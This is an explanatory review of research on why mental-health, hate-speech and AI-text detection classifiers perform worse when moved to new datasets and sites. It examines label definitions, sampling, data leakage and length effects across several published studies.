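Pall and Yadav also compare how often each model chose each class on Kaggle and on the other sites, dividing the smaller rate by the larger. RoBERTa was correct about 94% of the time on Kaggle, so it must have chosen each class there roughly as often as the class occurred. How often it chose each class on the other two sites can then be estimated from the ratios.

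| | Normal | Depression | Anxiety or stress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle, labels | 29% | 57% | 15% |
| Reddit, labels | 81% | 7% | 12% |
| Reddit, RoBERTa's answers | 92% | 8% | 2% |
| Twitter, labels | 44% | 30% | 26% |
| Twitter, RoBERTa's answers | 55% | 45% | 1% |

On Reddit, RoBERTa predicted "depression" about as often as the label occurred, but mostly for the wrong comments. Its recall for that class was 83 percentage points lower than on Kaggle, so it found at most 17% of the comments labelled depression. At most about 15% of its depression predictions were therefore correct, compared with 7% for random picks.

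RoBERTa almost never predicted anxiety or stress for tweets, although a quarter of them had one of those labels. By the same calculation, Emotion-DistilRoBERTa labelled about 62% of tweets as depression, twice the true share, which largely explains why it was less accurate than a classifier that gives every tweet the same label.

Pall and Yadav treat a ratio below 0.5 as a severe disparity between sites. RoBERTa's ratio for depression on Reddit was 0.13, but even a perfect classifier's would have been about 0.12, because 6.6% of the Reddit comments had that label, compared with 56.6% of the Kaggle posts. Pall and Yadav acknowledge that class frequencies affect the ratio, but they still found ratios of only 0.11 to 0.29 on Reddit after adjusting for them. The fall in recall is easier to interpret because recall is calculated only from posts that have the label.

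Stress was the hardest class on Twitter. The three models that Pall and Yadav count as independent had AUCs of 0.522 to 0.535 for stress, and RoBERTa's confidence interval, 0.492 to 0.551, includes chance. On Reddit, BERT and RoBERTa scored 0.64 and 0.62 for stress, while the two models with earlier emotion training scored 0.73 and 0.76. The comments labelled stress actually expressed anger or annoyance, and those two models had already been trained to recognise anger. Their advantage for depression was much smaller, with scores of 0.61 and 0.63 against 0.60 for the others.

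### Short texts and the 64-token limit

All four models received at most the first 64 tokens (words or pieces of words) of each post, or roughly fifty words. This limit shortened 59% of the Kaggle test posts, 3% of the tweets and none of the Reddit comments.

The median Kaggle post had only 67 words, so a minority of very long posts raised the average. After the cut, the models received just the openings of long posts, along with short posts in full. The difference in length was still large, but smaller than the gap between the three collections' averages.

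Pall and Yadav attribute much of the failure to what long posts contain, such as the course of someone's symptoms, references to time and first-person disclosures. This is plausible, but the models received only the first fifty words of each post, which weakens the argument a little. Those words may contain none of these details if, for example, the writer begins by apologising for the post's length.

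The models could also have learned to use length as a shortcut on the Kaggle data. *CPC-CMS* (2025), a paper on choosing sentiment classifiers that uses the same dataset, gives "Huwaaa" as an example of a normal text. If normal texts there are usually short, a classifier can reduce its training loss by labelling short texts as normal, which would fit RoBERTa's predictions on Reddit. Length can't be the whole explanation, because tweets are only slightly longer and RoBERTa labelled nearly half of them as depression. Shortening the Kaggle posts to 13 words and scoring them again would test the effect of length. Any drop in AUC would be due to brevity, since the posts would keep their original labels.

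### Which words influenced the scores

Pall and Yadav used gradient saliency to find out which words the models relied on. This method measures how much the probability of a class changes when the numbers representing a word change slightly. They combined the results over 200 posts per site and listed the ten most influential words for each model and class.

Four models and four classes gave 16 lists per site. The Kaggle and Twitter lists shared no words in 14 of the 16 pairs and two words in each of the other pairs. Half the pairs of Kaggle and Reddit lists shared no words, and the largest overlap was three words. Pall and Yadav also compared the lists with 45 clinical terms. Up to three of the ten words in a Kaggle list matched these terms, but no words in the Reddit or Twitter lists did.

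A word can only be influential in posts that contain it, so different lists of influential words don't necessarily mean that the models worked differently on each site. "Insomnia" might strongly affect the depression score and still not appear in a sample of 200 tweets. Even a classifier that worked perfectly on both sites could produce two quite different lists.

Pall and Yadav compare the overlap with the near-zero overlap that random draws from a vocabulary of 50,265 tokens would give. Comparing two samples of 200 Kaggle posts would be more useful, because it would show how much the lists vary when the site stays the same. They computed the lists for only one of the five training runs, and warn that saliency rankings can change between runs and may not reflect how a model decides. Removing words from posts and scoring the posts again, as Ravuru and Srivastava did, would give stronger evidence.

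### How the Kaggle posts got their labels

Researchers rarely have clinical diagnoses for large numbers of social media users, so they use proxy labels instead, which are easier to collect. On Reddit, the proxy is often the forum, or subreddit, where someone posted. Boulila, Varone and colleagues (2026) describe three problems with this in *Leakage-Aware Calibrated Decision-Level Fusion for Mental-Health Text Classification*. The data cover only people willing to discuss their mental health in public, people can post in a depression forum without having depression, and people with different conditions often use similar language.

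The Kaggle dataset merges nine earlier datasets, according to Baselight's *Unlocking Mental Health Patterns through Statements*, a copy of the dataset's description. Several of the nine have names that suggest a single condition, including "Depression Reddit Cleaned", "Human Stress Prediction", "Mental Health Dataset Bipolar" and "Suicidal Tweet Detection Dataset". Another contains 3,000 conversations for training chatbots and presumably supplied some of the normal texts.

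So a post's class probably depends heavily on which source dataset it came from, and a classifier could predict the class from a source's common topics or the way its text was cleaned. The source is unlikely to match the class completely, since the full dataset has more than 16,000 normal texts and the chatbot conversations could supply only a fraction of them.

The dataset doesn't record which collection each text came from, so researchers can't simply train on eight of the collections and test on the ninth. They could identify the source of many texts by matching them against the original files. Pall and Yadav split the data randomly, which put posts from every collection in both the training and test sets.

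*Efficient or Powerful?* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared simple models with neural networks on the same Kaggle dataset. The simple models received only weighted counts of up to 1,000 words and word pairs, yet performed about as well as the neural networks. This suggests that the classes in this dataset can be separated largely by vocabulary. Some of that vocabulary will describe symptoms, and some may reflect where the posts came from.

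Ding and colleagues also state that the posts came mainly from platforms such as Reddit, Twitter and Facebook. Kaggle only hosts the file that Pall and Yadav used. Their models failed on Reddit comments and tweets even though the training data probably contained posts from both sites.

The classes are broader than their names suggest. *CPC-CMS* counts 52,681 texts in seven classes, while Pall and Yadav describe four. Pall and Yadav's class shares fit the original counts almost exactly if they merged the seven classes as follows.

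| Class in Pall and Yadav | Original labels that fit their share |
|---|---|
| Depression | Depression (15,404), suicidal (10,652), bipolar (2,777) |
| Stress | Stress (2,587), personality disorder (1,077) |
| Anxiety | Anxiety (3,841) |
| Normal | Normal (16,343, of which they seem to have removed some) |

If this is right, only about half of the depression class was labeled "depression" in the original file, and nearly a third of the stress class was labeled "personality disorder". Training on that stress class would do little to make a model rank angry tweets above other tweets.

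The high scores on Kaggle may be a little inflated. Boulila and colleagues studied another collection of 262,276 Reddit records, of which 113,081 were altered copies made to enlarge the dataset. After a random split, half of the test records were either an altered copy of a training record or the original of one. A search for similar wording flagged 29% of the test records, but 30% of those it left in still had a copy or original in the training set.

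Boulila and colleagues also cite a study by Hammad and Rababah in which macro-F1 fell from about 0.96 to 0.67 once pieces of the same post could no longer appear in both the training and test sets. Ding and colleagues report that the makers of the Kaggle dataset removed duplicates, so the problem there is probably much smaller. But nine public datasets could easily contain edited versions of the same posts, which removing exact duplicates would miss. Any such overlap would have inflated the starting AUC of 0.98 and made the later drop look larger.

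### Whether the emotion labels explain the drop

Pall and Yadav argue that their conversion of emotions into conditions did not cause the failure. They regrouped the labels and predictions in three other ways and recalculated the AUCs. With only two classes, normal and everything else, AUC still fell by 27% to 35% on Reddit and 35% to 39% on Twitter, about as much as before.

One of these checks appears to be a duplicate. Pall and Yadav put most weight on a grouping that merges anxiety and stress into a distress class, alongside normal and depression. Its results match the two-class results to the last digit for all four models on both sites, but its drops differ slightly from those of another grouping with the same three classes. Pall and Yadav most likely entered or calculated the two-class results twice.

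The larger problem is that every grouping still uses emotion labels. Merging anxiety with stress helps only with confusion between those two. A comment like "so sad they cancelled the show" still counts as depression under one grouping and as "not normal" under another, so a classifier that correctly finds no sign of illness is marked wrong under both. A joke about not having left bed for a month, meanwhile, may be labelled "amusement" and count as normal.

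The regroupings therefore show that the drop does not depend on distinctions between the three conditions. They cannot separate a change in the texts from a change in what the labels mean (concept shift). Pall and Yadav acknowledge in their limitations that separating the two would require people to label the Reddit comments and tweets for the conditions themselves. Researchers could also label a few hundred Kaggle posts by emotion. If the models' AUC on those familiar posts fell to about 0.65, the change in what the labels mean would account for most of the drop.

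The results for GoEmotions-RoBERTa are some evidence that the labels matter. The model had already been trained on the Reddit collection, yet its AUC there was only 0.70 after training on the Kaggle posts. Unfamiliar language is a weak explanation for this, although the later training may have erased some of what the model had learned. Further training on 625 labelled Reddit comments raised its AUC to 0.93, so the comments contain enough information to predict their labels. But that training taught the model both the style of the comments and the new meaning of the classes, so either could have caused the improvement.

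The drop from 0.98 to about 0.64 thus probably overstates how much a change of site alone harms these models' performance. Other stress classifiers have transferred much better (see a later section), so the near-chance result for stress on Twitter may come more from labelling anger as stress than from difficulty recognising stress in tweets.

### Earlier tests on people with depression

Researchers had found similar losses before, in a slightly different task. In *Do Models of Mental Health Based on Social Media Data Generalize?*, Harrigian, Aguirre and Dredze (2020) studied classifiers that judge whether a person has depression from that person's posts, instead of judging each post separately. Using five datasets from Twitter and Reddit, they found substantial losses when moving classifiers between platforms, and several confounding factors that could make researchers overestimate performance.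 *Comparative Analysis of Neural Network Architectures*, a later comparison of depression detectors on Reddit, Twitter and Facebook, also found a consistent drop across platforms.

Time is one such confounder. If the posts by people with depression come mostly from 2015 and those by the comparison group from 2018, the names of politicians and television shows will help predict who has depression. The meanings of words also change. "Isolation", for instance, might describe loneliness in 2019 and a public health rule in 2020. *The Problem of Semantic Shift in Longitudinal Monitoring of Social Media* (2022) examined attempts to estimate how depression changed during the COVID-19 pandemic, on which earlier studies had disagreed. It found that taking such changes in meaning into account when choosing a classifier's vocabulary can help it generalise better.

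Many datasets identify people with depression by searching for self-disclosures such as "I was just diagnosed with depression". People who announce a diagnosis may differ from those who keep it private, and a classifier can learn to recognise the kind of person who announces one. *Then and Now* (2022) reports personality-related bias in datasets built this way. It also notes that these datasets often use one statement to label posts from a long and variable period, during which the person may have recovered.

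Topic can be just as misleading. A common design takes people with depression from a support forum and the comparison group from a general one, so a classifier can succeed by detecting talk about mental health. Nguyen, Yates and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Generalizability of Depression Detection by Leveraging Clinical Questionnaires*, tested what happens when this design changes but the site does not. All three of their datasets came from Reddit:

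- TRT has 6,805 people from the depression forum r/depression and 57,155 from r/AskReddit, a general question forum.
- eRisk has 214 people who reported a diagnosis and 1,493 others, and it keeps posts from mental-health forums.
- RSDD has about 9,000 people who reported a diagnosis and 107,000 matched others, and it leaves out posts from mental-health forums.

A BERT-based classifier trained on TRT had an AUC of 0.98 on held-out people from the same dataset, 0.84 on eRisk and 0.66 on RSDD. The drop to 0.66 is almost as large as the drop for Pall and Yadav's BERT on Reddit comments. Here the labels were at least meant to identify the same condition, though joining a depression forum is a different criterion from reporting a diagnosis.

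A poor threshold also contributed to the eRisk result. The classifier ranked people fairly well, but its F1 for the depressed group was 0.15. Labelling everyone as depressed would give an F1 of about 0.22 at that dataset's overall class frequencies.

Nguyen and colleagues then built nine detectors for the symptoms in PHQ-9, a standard screening questionnaire for depression, and trained the final classifier only on the detectors' scores. AUC fell from 0.98 to 0.92 on TRT but rose from 0.66 to 0.78 on RSDD. When they added a tenth score that training could adjust freely to predict the label, AUC rose back to 0.95 on TRT and fell to 0.59 on RSDD.

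## Hate-speech classifiers and datasets that define hate differently

Hate-speech classifiers also do much worse on new datasets, and researchers have traced more of the causes. In the most recent test, Shubeli, Vilenchik and Golan (*Self-Train, Then Buy*, 2026) trained BERT on one of three English datasets and tested it on the other two without adapting it. The AUCs, listed in the table, average 0.672.

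| Trained on | Tested on Davidson | Tested on HatEval | Tested on HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | – | 0.704 | 0.690 |
| HatEval | 0.703 | – | 0.669 |
| HateXplain | 0.612 | 0.655 | – |

A random hateful post scored higher than a random harmless one about two times in three. Hateful posts make up 53% of the Davidson test set and 41% of the other two, but this difference doesn't affect AUC.

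Shubeli and colleagues don't report how well each classifier did on its own dataset, so the exact size of the drop is unknown. It is probably large, because further training on 2,000 labelled posts from the target raised the average AUC to 0.891 (a later section describes this).

Having more source posts did not help. The HateXplain classifier had the most training posts of the three (7,334, compared with 2,000 for HatEval) but the lowest AUC on both of its targets. Each classifier was trained only once, though, so differences of a few points may be chance. The HatEval classifier did not reach 85% confidence on any of about 7,000 unlabelled posts from the other two datasets, so it wasn't overconfident in the way Pall and Yadav's models were.

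### Reducing three label schemes to two classes

Davidson and colleagues built their dataset in 2017 by searching Twitter for words in Hatebase, a lexicon of hateful terms. Crowdworkers labelled about 24,800 of the tweets as hate speech, offensive language or neither. Because of the search, most of the tweets are crude, and only 17% have the label "neither".

HatEval comes from a 2019 competition on detecting hate against women and immigrants. It has 9,000 English training tweets, 42% of them hateful, and a separate test set. HateXplain, from 2021, contains posts from Twitter and the lightly moderated site Gab. Three people labelled each post.

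Shubeli and colleagues had to turn these labels into "hate" and "not hate". In the Davidson dataset, they counted a tweet as hate if most annotators called it hateful, or if most called it offensive and at least one called it hateful. Tweets of the second kind make up 69.8% of the resulting hate class. The "not hate" class contains only tweets labeled "neither". The team left out all other offensive tweets, which removed almost two-thirds of the dataset.

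A classifier can therefore do well on this version of Davidson largely by separating crude tweets from clean ones. Shubeli and colleagues acknowledge that their Davidson results partly measure the detection of offensive language. Detecting offensive language is also easier than telling it apart from hate. Kim (2025), in *Modeling Offensive Language as a Distinct Class for Hate Speech Detection*, found that a RoBERTa classifier struggled mainly with that distinction, while clean posts were comparatively easy to separate.

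They treated HateXplain differently, leaving out posts that most annotators called offensive but counting a post as "not hate" when its three annotators chose three different labels. Suppose one annotator calls a post hateful and another calls it offensive. If the third also calls it offensive, the post counts as hate under the Davidson rule but is left out under the HateXplain rule. If the third calls it neither, it counts as "not hate" under the HateXplain rule.

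### Search terms and prolific authors

Researchers search for particular words because abuse is rare. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, cite an estimate that 0.1% to 3% of tweets are abusive, so a random sample of 10,000 would contain 10 to 300 abusive ones. A search finds many more, but the choice of words also influences what the abusive posts are about.

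The best-studied example is a dataset Waseem and Hovy published in 2016, which was then the most frequently used in the field. According to *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019), they collected 130,000 tweets containing at least one of seventeen terms and labelled about 16,800 of them as racist, sexist or neither. Most of the sexist tweets came from arguments about an Australian television show, and most of the racist ones were anti-Muslim.

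Many tweets in the dataset were about women in sport, particularly whether women should commentate on football. Wiegand and colleagues found that "commentator", "football", "announcer" and "sport" were among the ten words most strongly associated with abuse. They trained a classifier on the dataset and ran it on 500 other tweets that mentioned football or sport. It labelled 70% of them abusive, but the researchers read the tweets and judged at most 5% to be abusive, so more than nine in ten of the tweets it flagged were not abusive.

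They then merged all the finer categories into "abusive" and "not abusive", trained the same kind of classifier on each of six datasets, and tested each one on the others. The table gives the F1 scores, in percent, for three of the datasets, with in-domain scores on the diagonal.

| Trained on | Tested on Wikipedia comments | Tested on Founta (Twitter) | Tested on Waseem and Hovy (Twitter) |
|---|---|---|---|
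| Wikipedia comments | 88.2 | 85.8 | 60.3 |
| Founta | 84.7 | 87.3 | 64.8 |
| Waseem and Hovy | 61.2 | 60.9 | 80.5 |

A classifier trained on the Wikipedia dataset and tested on the Founta tweets, or the reverse, scored only 1.5 to 3.5 points lower than one trained on the target dataset. Between the two Twitter datasets, the drop was 16 to 26 points. The Wikipedia and Founta datasets both started as random samples, to which researchers added abusive posts. About three-quarters of the abusive posts in each contain a word from a lexicon of abusive terms, compared with 44% in Waseem and Hovy's dataset. Insults like "idiot" are abusive on both sites, so a classifier that relies on them transfers well.

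These datasets differ in more than how researchers sampled them, so *Investigating Sampling Bias in Abusive Language Detection* (Razo and Kübler, 2020) applied both sampling methods to the same collections. On Wikipedia comments, F1 for the abusive class was 66% with random samples and 52% with samples chosen by topic. On a larger set of news-site comments, it was 34% with random samples and 29% with samples chosen by topic. Razo and Kübler concluded that the source of the text can matter more than the sampling method. But they trained and tested on the same kind of sample, so their results measure how hard each sample is to classify, not how well a classifier trained on it transfers to other data.

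Very few people wrote the hateful tweets in Waseem and Hovy's dataset, too. In *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think* (2019), Arango, Pérez and Poblete found that two people wrote 65% of them. The researchers calculated that a program that labelled all tweets by those two people hateful, and all other tweets harmless, would have an F1 of 87%.

Arango and colleagues also re-examined two neural classifiers with published F1 scores of 93% and 94% on this dataset. In both cases, information from the test tweets had leaked into training. One method learned its word representations from all the labelled tweets, including the test ones. The other duplicated the hateful tweets before splitting the data, so copies of the same tweet ended up in both the training and test sets. The researchers corrected these errors and then made the tests harder.

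| Test | First classifier, macro-F1 | Second classifier, macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 93.1% | 94.5% |
| Errors corrected | 73.1% | 79.6% |
| Same dataset, authors not in the training data | 43.9% | 34.9% |
| HatEval | 47.5% | 47.2% |
| HatEval, after retraining with more authors | 51.6% | 54.1% |

The first two rows are for classification into three classes, and the others are for two. On tweets by new authors, the second classifier found only 3.5% of the hateful tweets and scored about as well as a program that never labels a tweet hateful.

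For the last row, Arango and colleagues limited each author to 250 tweets per class and added the hateful tweets from the Davidson dataset. F1 for HatEval's hateful tweets rose from about 21% to 53% for the first classifier and from 22% to 62% for the second. They see this as evidence that a wider range of authors helps. However, labelling every HatEval tweet hateful would give an F1 of 59% but a balanced accuracy of only 50%. Balanced accuracy fell from 54.2% to 53.4% for the first classifier and rose from 53.3% to 59.9% for the second. So the first classifier's F1 rose mostly because it labelled more tweets hateful, while the second got better at separating hateful tweets from the rest.

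### Hashtags in HatEval's official test set

How strongly a word or hashtag predicts the hate label can change within a single benchmark. In HatEval, tweets with certain hashtags or terms are labeled hateful at different rates in the official training set than in the official test set. Shubeli and colleagues therefore held back 2,000 of the official training tweets as their main test set and used the official test set as an extra check.

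The classifiers trained on Davidson and HateXplain were trained further on HatEval tweets, including 2,000 with human labels. They had AUCs of 0.871 and 0.865 on the held-back tweets, but the same method gave 0.657 and 0.683 on the official test set.

The official test tweets may also be harder in other ways. LLaMA-3, a language model given instructions and two example posts but no HatEval labels, had its score fall by about 0.04, from 0.799 to 0.763. The trained classifiers' scores fell by 0.18 to 0.21, so most of their loss probably came from cues they had learned from the training tweets, such as the hashtag in the two-cue example.

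### What the guidelines count as hate

*Toxic, Hateful, Offensive or Abusive?* (Fortuna, Soler-Company and Wanner, 2020) compared the written definitions behind six datasets. It concluded that most public datasets are incompatible because researchers define equivalent concepts in so many different ways.

Waseem and Hovy's guidelines list eleven signs of hate speech. A sexist or racial slur is enough, and so is criticism of a minority without a well-founded argument. Davidson and colleagues' definition depends more on purpose, requiring hatred towards a group or an intention to insult or humiliate its members, and it leaves out some uses of highly offensive words. HatEval's guidelines for immigrants cover insults, threats and claims that a group is competing for government resources. For gender, a tweet counts only if it expresses hatred towards women in particular.

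The table applies these guidelines to three invented posts. The labels are the most likely readings, and real annotators might disagree with some of them.

| Post | Waseem and Hovy | Davidson | HatEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A woman wishes a close friend a happy birthday and affectionately calls her a sexist slur | Sexist | Offensive, not hateful | Not hateful |
| "New arrivals get a flat in a week. My mum has waited nine years." | Probably racist | Neither | Hateful |
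| Someone calls gay men disgusting and says they shouldn't be teachers | Fits the definition, but neither "racist" nor "sexist" applies | Hateful | Not hateful, since it targets neither women nor immigrants |

A classifier that learned Davidson's definition perfectly would still mislabel the second and third posts on HatEval. This is concept shift, so training on more posts from the source wouldn't help. The second post would also be missing from Davidson's training data, since it contains no word from a hate lexicon.

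Some guidelines also use information that a text classifier doesn't receive. Under Waseem and Hovy's rules, an ambiguous tweet on a relevant topic counts as hate speech if the author's screen name is offensive, so identical tweets from two people could get different labels.

Labels can be inconsistent even within one dataset. The instructions for a competition dataset of Wikipedia comments treat insults, threats and obscenity as kinds of toxicity, but Fortuna and colleagues found 301 comments labeled "insult" and 317 labeled "obscene" that were not labeled "toxic".

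### Different targets and different slang

Hate on two sites may be aimed at different people even when both sites' datasets define hate the same way. In *Causality Guided Representation Learning for Cross-Style Hate Speech Detection*, Zhao, Patwa and colleagues (2026) compared several platforms and found that they differed in which groups people attacked and how openly. They argue that a platform's moderation influences both. Where moderators delete slurs, for example, people may switch to hints and sarcasm, which a classifier trained on openly hateful posts will often miss.

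A classifier can also learn to treat the name of a group as a sign of abuse, as happened with CivilComments. In one of the datasets that Wiegand and colleagues examined, almost 80% of the 256 mentions of the word "Jew" were in abusive posts. "Hollywood" and "CBS" were also among the words most predictive of abuse, because many of the posts repeated a conspiracy theory about Jews controlling the media. On a site where people discuss Jewish holidays or new films, a classifier that had learned these associations would wrongly flag many posts.

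Dialect causes a similar problem, partly because annotators misjudge it. Razo and Kübler describe a 2019 study by Sap and colleagues, who found that annotators unfamiliar with African-American English too often labelled tweets in that dialect abusive. Annotators labelled fewer of those tweets abusive when the researchers pointed out the dialect and the author's likely race beforehand. A classifier trained on the original labels learns to treat the dialect as a sign of abuse, so it will make more errors on sites where more people use that dialect.

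Larger and newer models have similar difficulties when the language also changes. Bokaei, Magdy and Webber (2026), in *When Does Hate Transfer?*, fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-3 separately on hate-speech data in 14 languages. Most of the datasets defined hate in broadly similar ways. Each model had a macro-F1 score between 75% and 96% on the language it was trained on. The model trained on Urdu scored 85% on Hindi, as high as the model trained on Hindi. The model trained on Chinese scored only 38% on Arabic, where giving every post the same label would score about 33%.

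Of the factors Bokaei and colleagues measured, similarity between the languages best predicted which pairs worked. After reading examples, they hypothesized that shared cultural references may explain some of the remaining pattern. Their results can't show how much targets and slang matter within one language.

### Classifier error or disagreement about the label

If a classifier applied its source's definition perfectly to the target posts and answered only yes or no, its AUC would be one minus the share of posts on which the source and target definitions disagree, averaged over the target's two classes. Disagreement alone would produce the average AUC of 0.672 only if the definitions disagreed on about a third of the posts, by the same average.

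That is a lot, but possible for these datasets. LLaMA-3's confident answers differed from HateXplain's labels on 35% of posts, almost always because the model classified as hateful a post that was not labeled hateful in the dataset. Several prompts asked about offensive language as well as hate, so different definitions may explain part of this gap.

Annotators also disagree when they have the same instructions. For roughly 3,300 of the 4,700 "hate" tweets in the reduced Davidson dataset, most annotators chose "offensive" and at least one chose "hateful". With different annotators, many of these tweets could have received no "hateful" votes, and the team would have left them out. Shubeli and colleagues cite studies by Leonardelli and colleagues and by Fleisig and colleagues as evidence that such disagreement can reflect legitimate differences in interpretation. If so, some posts may have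 no single correct label, and no classifier can match every annotator.

However, several of the largest drops occurred even though the definition stayed the same. Arango and colleagues' classifiers failed on tweets by new authors from the same dataset, which the same people had labelled. HatEval's training and test tweets came from the same competition. Few readers would call 70% of ordinary tweets about football abusive under any of these guidelines. Classifier error alone can therefore cause a near-chance result.

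For the six transfers, it is unknown how much of the shortfall from a perfect AUC comes from disagreement about the label and how much from classifier error. Researchers could measure this by relabeling a few hundred posts from each target under the source's guidelines, then scoring the classifier against both sets of labels. If AUC rose from 0.67 with the original labels to 0.85 with the new ones, disagreement about the label would account for about half of the shortfall. If AUC hardly changed, nearly all of the shortfall would be classifier error.

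### A test on new posts in Bangla

In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Tisha, Tabassum and colleagues (2026) trained six classifiers on about 120,000 Bangla posts from several public datasets. The best, BanglaBERT, was pretrained on Bangla text and classified 91.4% of held-back posts correctly. The team then assembled about 200 new posts, mostly from Facebook, Twitter and YouTube, and labelled 70 as explicit hate, 60 as implicit hate and 70 as not hateful. On these posts, BanglaBERT's accuracy fell to 75.3%. The accuracy of the weakest classifier, which used an older kind of word representation, fell from 84.3% to 62.0%.

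The public datasets had also drawn on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube, so these drops occurred even without a move to a new site. They depended heavily on whether the hate was explicit or implicit. BanglaBERT scored 88.2% on explicit hate and 63.4% on implicit hate. The implicit figure comes from only 60 posts and has a margin of error of about 12 points, but chance alone cannot explain a gap this large.

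Emojis often carried the implied meaning. One post calls someone a great patriot and adds a laughing face, which turns the compliment into mockery. When the team deleted emojis instead of translating them into Bangla words, BanglaBERT's F1 fell from 0.75 to 0.63.

The annotators of the new posts agreed well with one another, with a kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. This shows that they applied the same standard, but not that it matched the standard behind the training data. Tisha and colleagues define hate speech as an attack based on characteristics such as race, religion or disability, but their examples of implicit hate include the joke about the patriot and a remark that a girl looks like a television villain. The training labels have problems too. The paper's examples from a public dataset include a travel advisory for British citizens that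 is labeled "hate speech".

Other posts are ambiguous without their context. BanglaBERT gave "Great! Waiting to see more!" a hate score of only 0.08, although the annotators had judged it hateful mockery. Under a different post, the same words could be sincere praise.

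## Detectors of AI-written posts

Whether AI wrote a post is a matter of fact, so detectors of AI-written text avoid most of the disagreement over definitions that complicates hate speech detection, but they also fail on new data. *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content* (Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues, 2026) tested several detectors on Fox8-23, a collection of tweets from AI-run accounts and from people.

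XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual relative of BERT, had an AUC of 0.974 on MultiSocial, the dataset it was trained on, and 0.582 on Fox8-23. The AUC of OSM-Det, another team's detector, dropped from 0.999 to 0.620. Trokhymovych and colleagues also trained XLM-RoBERTa on their own dataset, and its AUC dropped from 0.969 to 0.714.

| Detector | MultiSocial | AIGTBench | Data of Trokhymovych and colleagues | Fox8-23 |
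|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-RoBERTa trained on MultiSocial | 0.974 | 0.935 | 0.700 | 0.582 |
| OSM-Det, trained on AIGTBench | 0.675 | 0.999 | 0.603 | 0.620 |
| XLM-RoBERTa trained on the team's own data | – | – | 0.969 | 0.714 |
| Binoculars, no training | 0.709 | 0.740 | 0.665 | 0.550 |

Binoculars measures how improbable a text is under one language model, relative to how improbable a second model's predictions are under the first. A low ratio suggests that a machine wrote the text. Binoculars wasn't trained on any of these datasets, so its poor performance on Fox8-23 can't come from a shortcut learned from them. Fox8-23 is probably hard for any detector, which would explain part of each drop in the table.

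The MultiSocial classifier transferred well to AIGTBench, where it scored 0.935, although the two datasets have no site in common. MultiSocial has posts from Discord, Gab, Telegram, Twitter and WhatsApp, while AIGTBench has texts from Medium, Quora and Reddit. The same classifier did little better than chance on the tweets in Fox8-23, even though it had been trained on Twitter posts.

### What changed between the datasets

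The datasets differ in how researchers obtained the AI-written texts. For *MultiSocial*, Macko, Kopal and colleagues (2024) took about 58,000 human posts in 22 languages and had seven language models rephrase each one three times in a row, so each AI version has roughly the same content as the human post. The texts in AIGTBench also came largely from reworking existing material, for example by polishing articles or expanding summaries.

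Trokhymovych and colleagues used language models to write new replies in real discussions on Reddit and Telegram, at points where a person had replied. The models therefore determined the content of each reply as well as its wording. The bots in Fox8-23, which posted on Twitter in 2023, also generated both.

Suppose someone posts "bus late AGAIN lol 3rd time this wk". An AI rephrasing might be "The bus is late once more, for the third time this week." A detector trained on such pairs can learn to recognise tidied-up complaints. A bot replying to the original post might write "Ugh, the worst! Hope you still make it on time." That reply isn't a tidied version of someone's text, so it may contain few of the signs the detector learned.

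Trokhymovych and colleagues conclude that rephrased text doesn't prepare a detector for real bots. Consistent with this, the classifier they trained on composed replies, with no tweets in its training data, did better on Fox8-23 than the MultiSocial classifier. But the two training sets also differ in their human writers, their topics and the models that wrote the AI text, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rephrasing. The conclusion also fits an earlier benchmark, *Who Said That?* (2023), which found real AI-written posts from Quora and its Chinese counterpart Zhihu harder to detect than simulated ones.

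The effect of the generating model is easier to isolate because Gemma-3n (8 billion parameters) and Qwen3 (235 billion) wrote replies for largely the same conversations. The MultiSocial classifier had an AUC of 0.812 on Gemma's replies and 0.596 on Qwen's. The classifier trained on replies from both models scored 0.978 and 0.961. A new generator can therefore lower a detector's AUC about as much as all the other differences between MultiSocial and these conversations combined.

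Short posts are harder for almost every detector because they contain less evidence. The team's own XLM-RoBERTa scored 0.920 on messages of under 50 characters and 0.990 on those of over 150. The MultiSocial classifier scored 0.632 and 0.786 on the same two groups. Length can't explain why the MultiSocial classifier did so much worse on this dataset than on MultiSocial, because the human posts in MultiSocial average only 13 words.

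Length could matter more for OSM-Det. *Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?* (2024), which introduced it, reports about 94% accuracy on texts under 150 characters and above 98% on longer ones, and excludes the shorter texts from its estimates of how much AI text is on social media. But on the conversation replies, OSM-Det had an AUC of only 0.591 for messages above 150 characters. One possible reason is that these replies are in 17 languages and OSM-Det was trained only on English.

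### Changing the site and little else

Macko and colleagues better isolated the effect of the site. They trained seven detectors on English and Spanish posts from one site at a time and tested them on all five sites. The same AI models had rephrased the posts in the same way for every site, so the main difference was where the human posts came from. The table gives the average AUC of the seven detectors.

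| Trained on | Discord | Gab | Telegram | Twitter | WhatsApp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discord | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Gab | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Telegram | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Twitter | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| WhatsApp | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.97 |

Detectors score 0.97 on average when tested on the site they were trained on and 0.92 when tested on another. Most of the large drops occur in detectors trained on Discord, where the median post has nine words, half as many as on Twitter or WhatsApp. The worst case was a detector based on LLaMA-3, which scored 0.99 on Discord and 0.72 on Twitter. When trained on Telegram instead, it scored 0.97 on Twitter. Macko and colleagues suggest that Telegram is a good source of training data because its posts vary so much in length and form.

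Trokhymovych and colleagues also found little difference between sites. Their XLM-RoBERTa scored 0.980 on Reddit and 0.954 on Telegram, a gap they think may come from Reddit's longer messages. Both sites were in the training data, so the results don't test transfer, but they do show that neither site is too difficult to classify.

The MultiSocial classifier had trained on Telegram posts but scored only 0.723 on the team's Telegram messages. OSM-Det had trained on Reddit texts but scored 0.581 on the team's Reddit comments, many of which were not in English. Since these detectors failed on sites they had trained on when the AI text came from a different process, and mostly worked on new sites when the process stayed the same, the site can't be the main cause of the drops on Fox8-23.

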